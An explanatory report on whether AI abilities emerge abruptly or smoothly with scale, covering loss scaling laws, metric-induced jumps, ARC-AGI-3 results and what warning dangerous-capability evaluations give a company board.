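# Sudden jumps and smooth trends in AI capabilities: how much warning evaluations can give a company board

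## Evaluation trends and what counts as a warning

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. When testers run the same test on one model after another, the results form an evaluation trend, which a company's directors can watch for signs of danger. The trend gives early notice if abilities build up gradually, because scores rise well before the danger does. But if abilities appear all at once, scores may stay flat until the dangerous model already exists. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether abilities arrive gradually or suddenly, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, published internal measurements relevant to the question.

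### Training, scale and loss

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good outputs. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, in this stage.

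Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token, and the model's loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss and gives the same information on another scale.

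Scale means the size of a training run. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) measure it by the number of computing operations used in training and the number of parameters. The amount of training data matters too, but they do not plot abilities against it because many families of models use the same number of training examples at every size. They warn that no single number captures scale. For example, Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but took about as much computing to train.

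Loss has fallen with scale in a strikingly regular way. Researchers describe the pattern with a power law, roughly

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

where C is the computing used in training, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Every tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part by the same fraction. Wei and colleagues cite curves of this kind that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. A common explanation for the regularity is averaging. Loss pools a vast number of predictions about spelling, grammar, chess moves and tax law, and a sudden gain on any one of them barely shifts the total.

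A score on a single task involves much less averaging, so it is less steady. It also depends on the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Suppose the probability a model gives to the right answer to a sum rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The loss on that answer halves, from 13.8 to 6.9. If the tester takes only the model's most likely answer and marks it right or wrong, the score almost certainly stays at zero. Wei and colleagues found this pattern on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, where loss improved among small models whose scores were still close to chance.

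Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the same conclusion with OpenAI's wider record, in which loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone tracking only loss would have seen almost no progress in those years, though the finished models became far more useful.

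### Tests for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how far a model can get, alone or with a person's help, towards a seriously harmful result. Testers work under controlled conditions and try to get the model's best performance, because a low score from a test run with little effort would be falsely reassuring.

To evaluate AI models' cyber capabilities, the UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model, completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged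 16. Mythos Preview also finished the entire attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before.

Both results come from the same runs. The new model completed a little over a third more steps than the old one, and it completed 30% of attacks, while the old model completed none. A network's owner cares most about completed attacks, but an analyst trying to anticipate the next model probably learns more from the steps.

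Both numbers need careful interpretation because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. Performance was also still rising at the budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, so 22 steps is the result for that budget and not an upper limit. The institute expects that networks without defences will soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. It will then need a harder test, which will start without past results to show a trend.

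Biological capabilities are harder to evaluate, because nobody can safely let a model attempt the real task and a realistic simulation is hard to build. Some evaluations ask the model written questions about laboratory methods. A randomised trial is more direct. Researchers recruit people with little laboratory training, let one group use an AI model while the other has only ordinary sources such as the internet, and compare how many in each group complete harmless tasks that require the relevant skills. The difference is an estimate of how much the model helped. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (Righetti, 2026) discusses the role of such trials in AI safety testing. The trials are slow because people need time to learn and practise, and a newer model may well have replaced the one tested before the results are in.

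Test results matter to a company mostly in relation to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. Thresholds usually describe a real-world ability, such as giving substantial help towards a biological weapon to a person with basic scientific training. No test measures this directly, so staff have to judge whether a set of scores shows that a model has reached the threshold, and careful people can disagree.

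Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would instead agree "common limits" on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Such a limit is easier to check than a threshold in words, but it is only loosely connected to any particular danger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to text that does occur. They expect auditors to catch anything this crude and worry more about subtler versions. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits.

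### What reaches the board

Directors oversee the people who run evaluations, and they can press management to add safeguards, delay a release or hold back a training run. Risk managers in many industries give their boards key risk indicators, which are numbers that should change before harm occurs. A bank, for example, tracks the share of borrowers who are a month behind on their payments, because late payments rise before defaults. An AI company could similarly track the average number of steps its models complete in a simulated cyberattack. A count of real break-ins by its models would come too late to be a warning, because it rises only once the harm has begun.

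Directors receive these indicators at intervals and after a delay. When a model finishes training or reaches a checkpoint worth testing, staff run the tests, check the odd results and write a report. Executives read the report, and it goes into the papers for the next board meeting. If the board meets quarterly, that meeting may be almost three months away, and the company's engineers may be using the model every day by then.

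Warning time is the time between the first signal a board could act on and the moment a model crosses the capability threshold. Directors cannot act on a result they have not seen, or on a rise that could easily be noise. For example, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack might succeed in one or five if the test were repeated. A model crosses the threshold when it acquires the ability, which may happen partway through training, before anyone has tested it. If the first clear signal comes from a model that has already crossed the threshold, the board had no warning time.

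### Smooth, predictable and slow

Disputes about sudden jumps often confuse three questions. The first is whether progress is smooth, meaning that no step is much larger than the steps before it. The second is whether progress is predictable, meaning that someone who had the earlier results could have forecast the later ones. The third, which matters most to a board, is whether progress is slow enough to act on. That depends as much on how fast the company can respond as on the models.

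Smooth progress can leave very little time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses a model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The forecast doesn't require a sudden jump, but a company that started preparing at the 20% point and needed four years would be too late.

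An abrupt change can be easy to foresee. A pond freezes abruptly once it is cold enough, but anyone with a thermometer and a weather forecast can predict this the evening before, because the temperature falls gradually and its link to ice is well known. A board could tolerate abrupt changes in AI abilities if it could track a quantity with a similarly well-known link to those abilities.

A smooth trend can also be hard to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line in two segments to the losses that OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fitted line has no sudden drop, but a forecaster who had extended the earlier segment would have been wrong within months. The plot shows loss against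 calendar date. Raschka wanted to see it against training computation, which would help show whether the newer models had departed from the old relation between scale and loss or had only moved along it faster. The acceleration matters to directors in either case, because they have to act according to the calendar.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show which abilities arrive at which level of loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

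### The two rival claims

Wei and colleagues argue that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted them. On the tasks they collected, performance stays near chance as training computation grows, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and then climbs well above it. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance after a large increase in scale, without the major change of architecture they had proposed. Wei and colleagues accept that a metric with no partial credit can hide steady improvement, but they call this at best an incomplete explanation, because the same pattern appears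 on classification tasks, where an answer has no parts to credit. If they are right, a flat run of dangerous-capability scores is weak evidence that the next model will be safe.

The opposing view is that the jumps are an artefact of the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), treats this as the field's central dispute and cites Schaeffer and co-workers for that view. On this account, a model's underlying ability improves steadily with scale, but an all-or-nothing metric gives no credit for partly right answers and so hides the improvement until wholly right answers become common. Scoring the same answers with partial credit, or measuring the probability that the model gives to the right one, would therefore show a gradual rise instead of a jump. A company could then get earlier warning by changing what it measures, for example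 by showing its directors the number of steps completed in a simulated attack as well as the number of attacks that succeeded.

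## What it means for an ability to appear abruptly

The idea that AI abilities can appear abruptly comes from a contrast between how a model's loss and its specific abilities change as models get larger. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that developers could forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, often very accurately, but could not forecast which specific things it would be able to do. This combination worried them because predictable loss gives a company the confidence to pay for a larger model, but the company learns what that model can do only after training it.

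The clearest example is three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, came in eight sizes. Versions with fewer than about 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, made a similar leap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. Google models that write computer programs made a smaller jump. The share of their programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

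Ganguli and colleagues compare a single ability to a day's weather, which is harder to forecast than the seasonal average. They say it is unclear when or why the abrupt changes happen.

### The 2022 definition and its examples

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

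The table shows their main examples. The number in brackets is how many model sizes they list for each family, but a plotted curve can have fewer points. The last column compares the training computation of the first successful model with that of the next smaller model in its family.

| Ability | Model family | First size above chance (parameters) | Training operations | Increase over next smaller model |
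|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (8) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | LaMDA (13) | 68 billion | about 10^23 | 5 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (8) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 (8) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher (4) | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
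| MMLU | Chinchilla (4) | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM (3) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 times |
| Benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on maths problems | LaMDA (13) | 68 billion | about 10^23 | 5 times |

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues call a technique like this emergent if it has no effect or makes results worse until the model is large enough.

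A model can score above chance on a task and still fail most of the time. The table lists three-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where the model still got more than nine sums in ten wrong. There is also no agreed cut-off for "near chance", so when Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, they called a task emergent only if two of them agreed. They counted 67 emergent tasks. No type of task stood out clearly, and arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a relatively low share.

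"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" cautions that the sizes in the table are not fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed at 175 and 137 billion parameters, although it had used less training computation than either. The paper suggests better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got a similar effect at 11 billion, and OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. All of these models are now out of date, as are the sizes at which their abilities appeared.

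### A formula for abruptness

The developers of BIG-Bench wanted a number for how abrupt a curve is, so that they wouldn't have to judge by eye. They defined two. Take the scores of a family of models in order of size. Let R be the difference between the best and worst scores, and let d stand for the changes in score from each model to the next larger one. Then

breakthroughness = s·R / √median(d²)

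linearity = s·R / √mean(d²), up to a constant that depends on the number of models

where s is +1 if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score, and −1 otherwise. One enormous step barely affects the median but raises the mean a lot. A curve with a single leap therefore gets a high breakthroughness and a low linearity.

Berti and colleagues give an example with four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise, R, is 85 points, made up of steps of 5, 10 and 70. The typical step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5. Linearity, without the constant, is about 2.1. Four evenly spaced scores would give 3 on both measures.

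*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used breakthroughness, under the name "emergence score", to look for possible cases of emergence. Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off was 100. They think a curve with a value between 20 and 100 could reasonably count as abrupt too, though their own example scores below 20. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a high value only suggests emergence.

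The formula has two weaknesses that matter for reading an evaluation trend. First, it can give a high value to a trivial change. Five models that score 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% and 3.0% get a breakthroughness of 20, more than twice the value for the climb from 5% to 90%. Second, it uses model size only to put the models in order, so a jump in score gets the same value whether the two models are nearly equal in size or one is a hundred times larger.

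### Absent, sharp and unpredictable

People use "emergent" to mean at least three things. An ability can be absent in small models and present in large ones. Its rise can be sharp, meaning that most of it happens over a narrow range of scale. Or its rise can be unpredictable from smaller models. The 2022 definition links absence in small models directly to unpredictability, while Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence by sharpness and unpredictability. In practice, the three properties do not always occur together.

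An ability that starts out absent can still be predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve. Researchers predicted this curve from small models by relating performance to a few general measures of capability rather than directly to model size.

An ability can also appear gradually. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across two sets of openly available models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. This is the most direct revision of the 2022 picture, which was based on a handful of model families. It doesn't refute that picture, because pooling thousands of models with different designs and training data could blur a sharp rise that happened at a different size in each family.

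The same analysis shows that a trend can be unpredictable without being sharp, and without the ability being absent in smaller models. On the harder benchmarks, gains became erratic above roughly 84 billion parameters, and on three of them scores fell.

An ability can also improve sharply after it has already appeared. Google's program-writing models solved some problems before their score doubled. Sharp rises can be predictable, too. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports six tasks on which performance rose steeply once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, with accuracy following a similar pattern in models of different sizes. Someone who had seen this in one model would have had a good idea of when to expect it in the next.

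The sharper a change is, the harder it is to predict from a single curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits curves made of several segments joined at breaks. It considers an ideal case in which unlimited repeated training runs have averaged out all the noise. Even then, if a break is sharp enough, as in its example of four-digit addition, points too far before the break do not determine what comes after. A forecaster who has only those earlier points needs to track some other quantity.

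Another definition of emergence, which Berti and colleagues adopt from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), comes from the study of complex systems. By this definition, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler internal mechanism explains the behaviour. An abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against this definition. For a board, the internal mechanism matters mainly if finding it would help predict what the next model can do, while sharpness and unpredictability matter regardless of the mechanism.

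### Abrupt along which axis?

How steep a curve looks depends on its horizontal axis. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose by about 7 points between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and by 72 points between those with 13 and 175 billion. When the models are simply listed in order, the last step looks ten times as large as the one before it, but it also covers a far larger increase in size. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the slope rises from about 24 points per tenfold increase to about 64, a factor of less than three. On an ordinary axis, the slope falls from about 1.1 points per billion parameters to about 0.4.

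Researchers nearly always use the logarithmic axis because loss falls by a regular fraction with each tenfold increase in scale, and because developers tend to plan their models in multiples of the previous one. This choice of axis partly explains the "hockey stick" shape of the famous graphs.

Whether an ability appears at the same scale in two models can also depend on whether scale is measured in parameters or training computation. Gopher and Chinchilla both beat chance on MMLU with about the same amount of training computation, although Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion.

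Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity. The curves looked much like those plotted against computation, because computation and perplexity were correlated in Gopher and Chinchilla. They warned that this correlation might not hold in the future.

A developer can also plot performance against training steps by testing a single model at many checkpoints. Ganguli and colleagues note that researchers have seen abrupt changes there too. This axis has a practical advantage, because a company can save as many checkpoints as it likes but might train only a few sizes of model.

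Directors mostly see test results plotted by model release date. Over time, models get larger, but data, training methods and the tools for running the tests also improve, so a jump on such a chart is weak evidence about the effect of scale. The chart does show how much time the company had between one result and the next.

### Few models and one run of each

Wei and colleagues list four sizes of Gopher, at 0.4, 1.4, 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. The first three scored close to chance on MMLU and the last scored 60%. This fits the 2022 definition, since the ability is absent in the smaller models and present in the largest. But we can't tell whether the rise was sharp, because the list has no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. The score could have jumped at 100 billion or climbed steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues say that testing too few large models can cause apparent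 emergence, as can the choice of metric, which the next section covers. A company that trains each flagship model with many times the computation of the last will have the same gap in its own record.

Each point on such a curve usually comes from a single training run, but training begins from random numbers, and a different starting point, or seed, can give a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple counting and addition tasks, using hundreds of seeds at each size, then tested them on longer problems than any they had seen in training. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't. Even with the same data and training settings, a curve that used one seed across all sizes could be close to a straight line or show a sudden breakthrough,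 depending on the seed.

As model size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped. The jump was real for any one model, but a forecaster could have estimated its probability from many runs at each size. Doing that many runs is feasible for tiny models but not for a flagship model. Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters when they partly reset and retrained language models with 0.5 billion parameters, but nobody has done the experiment at the scale of current systems.

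An average over many questions can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. A company can easily check for such hidden changes by splitting its test results by difficulty.

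### A new prompt for an old model

In 2022 Kojima and co-workers reported that the largest GPT-3 model did better on reasoning problems when the prompt told it to think step by step. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020, so it is unclear whether the ability appeared then or in 2022.

Wei and colleagues list this as an emergent ability of a model with 175 billion parameters. They track emergence by model size, so the date doesn't matter. Ganguli and colleagues describe the practical problem better. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to try an input that brings it out. "Absent" in the definition therefore means absent under the prompts that researchers had tried.

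A model's test results can depend heavily on the prompt. Berti and colleagues summarise a study by Lu and co-workers (2023), which tested four model families on 22 tasks. On 20 of them, the models did only slightly better than guessing when the prompt contained no worked examples. Lu and co-workers concluded that much of what looked like emergent reasoning was the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues doubt that this still holds for newer models, which do well on much harder reasoning tests.

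A new prompt can make an evaluation trend jump even if the company hasn't trained anything. To catch this, the company can rerun older models whenever it improves its testing method. If the old scores rise too, the jump came from the method, and the company has learned that a model already in use is more capable than it thought.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. Humans can solve every game. Every frontier model that the ARC Prize Foundation tried when it launched the test in March 2026 scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By November the best models had nearly solved it.

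| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score, if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). For November, the highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and the standard-setup scores from Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models.

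The two columns of scores differ because of the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that switching to OpenAI's setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, a larger gain than any between successive models in the table. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the public games, so the result isn't comparable with the official 7.8%. Even in the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning users told it to do.

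The ability emerged by the first clause of the 2022 definition, because it was absent in the spring and present by the autumn. Whether the rise was sharp depends on the measure. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change", but the standard-setup scores for Opus 4.6, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have a breakthroughness of only about 2.6, slightly below the value of 3 for a straight line. The figure is this low because of the Opus 5 result, without which the record would go from under 8% to over 60% in one step. Even with that result, someone who took the July score as the first real signal had about six weeks before a model doubled it.

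ARC Prize expected AI models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. But with OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that works out a game's rules then plays it about as efficiently as a human. Success on a single game may therefore come quite abruptly, even where the average over many games rises in stages.

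Developers have not published the models' sizes, so outsiders can't plot these results against scale, but they can plot them against scores on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's results from October and November, the models that scored between 57% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2 all scored below 6% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 88% on the older test and 30% on the new one, and the November models in the table scored between 93% and 96% on the older test. Plotted this way, ARC-AGI-3 scores rise steeply but not instantaneously, and a high score on ARC-AGI-2 looks like a sign that scores on ARC-AGI-3 are about to rise. In early July, though, a forecaster would have had little but near-zero ARC-AGI-3 scores from which to infer this.

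## The argument that the choice of metric creates the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues accept the scores published in 2022 but argue that many of the jumps came from how the answers were marked rather than from a sudden change in the models.

The argument's premise is that a model's error on each token falls smoothly with scale. The metric then converts this error into a score by a rule that is strongly curved or has a step. Small tests also cannot detect the low but real success rates of smaller models, so the start of the climb looks like a flat line at zero.

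### From smooth error to a sudden score

To illustrate the first premise, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law. For a model with N parameters, the loss on each token of the answer is

loss(N) = (c/N)^b

where b and c are positive constants. The power law for general text has an extra term for the part that no model can predict, but a sum has only one right answer, so here the loss can fall all the way to zero. The argument doesn't need this exact formula, only a smooth fall. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, that probability is

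p = e^(−loss)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the tester uses exact match, which gives one mark if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mark is

exact match = p × p × … × p = p^L

If a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. Token edit distance roughly measures this by counting the tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the model's answer.

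The table shows what happens for an answer of ten tokens. The last two columns are for a test with 200 questions.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average tokens right, out of 10 | Exact match (p^10) | Expected marks out of 200 | Chance of scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% | 21 | under 0.01% |
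| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 70 | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 120 | under 0.01% |

On ten-token answers, a model that improves from five correct tokens in ten to seven gains less than 3 percentage points on exact match. Improving from seven to nine adds another 32 points. One extra percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score when that accuracy is near 50%, and about 3.9 points, almost 200 times as much, when it is near 90%.

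Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single letter and there is nothing to multiply. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.53 over three model sizes. The usual grade is 1 if that probability is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, so it goes from 0 to 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right option, goes from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.22, where lower is better. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same scale.

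### What a score of zero can hide

With 200 questions and ten-token answers, a tester should expect one fully correct answer once per-token accuracy, p, reaches about 0.59. Below about 0.57, a score of zero is more likely than not. The score would therefore probably stay at zero while the model went from getting almost every token wrong to getting more than half of them right.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, since a test with 200 questions cannot show a success rate between zero and 1 in 200. The number of questions needed grows quickly. At p = 0.5, a tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A computer can easily write and mark that many arithmetic questions, but running that many simulated network attacks is infeasible when each attempt uses 100 million tokens.

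A success rate too low for a test to detect can still matter if someone can try many times. Zero successes in 200 attempts rules out, with 95% confidence, only true rates above about 1.5%. At a rate of 1.5%, someone who made another 200 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

How much a score of zero proves also depends on whether a failed attempt wipes out earlier progress. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests that split a dangerous task into milestones and start an AI agent from a prepared position before each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten of its tries at each. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 tries, where each try is at a single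 milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record supports that conclusion for only 10 tries. Both results assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared positions, which the test doesn't check.

Exact-match scoring reflects tasks where one mistake ruins the whole attempt. An attacker who can save progress and retry can recover from mistakes, and so can succeed with a much lower chance of getting each step right.

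### Three tests of the argument

For the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI let outsiders query in March 2023, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two worked examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on questions with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they marked the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. When they generated more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

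The results on the extra questions are strong evidence that the smaller models had some ability that the usual test was too small to detect. The evidence for smoothness is weaker. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one, so four data points can't show whether performance rose steadily or jumped between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues also find the edit-distance curves irregular for some answer lengths, and object that no error bounds or statistical test support the claimed match with the mathematical model. They add that the graph for the larger test set has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 1% to 10%.

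The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. If jumps came from the models, they should show up under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at 39 metrics and found possible jumps under at most five. In Wei's separate, hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under four metrics, and two of these, exact match and the right-or-wrong grade for multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the jumps.

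The 92% figure is less decisive than it looks because Schaeffer and colleagues don't compare it with the share of BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. Two metrics that score most of the tasks would account for most of the jumps even if they were no more likely than other metrics to produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that some curves will look like jumps by chance, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but multiplying their figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families gives roughly 90,000.

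A follow-up on Google's LaMDA models compares two metrics on the same tasks, which avoids the problem of how often each metric is used. The Brier score did not jump on tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade did. This is better evidence, but Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, and say that one of them showed no jump under the original metric either.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported ones, by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored each network by the share of images it rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with networks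 that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size, but when they gave credit only for getting several characters right together, the curve looked like the published jump on MMLU.

This argument proves that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth. It can't show that this happened in any particular language model. Testing that requires re-scoring the model's own answers with a different metric.

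### Does error on a single task fall smoothly?

The argument depends on loss falling smoothly on the tokens of a particular task. But the best evidence for smooth progress comes from loss on general text, which is an average and can hide a sudden gain on any one task.

The formula shows how much depends on this. If loss follows the power law, exact match on an answer of L tokens is

e^(−L·(c/N)^b)

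and multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as making the model L^(1/b) times smaller. For example, if loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a model needs about 2,000 times as many parameters to do as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. On a logarithmic size axis, then, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it any steeper. It can explain why small models score zero. How steeply the score rises afterwards depends on b, the rate at which loss on the task falls.

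GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If these scores equal the probability of a fully correct answer, the loss on the whole answer fell from about 2.5 to about 0.22, a factor of 11, while the model grew by a factor of 13. Loss on general text falls far more slowly as models grow. The improvement in addition may still have been smooth, but nobody could have inferred it from the scaling law for general text. A forecaster would have needed the loss on addition itself, from several smaller models.

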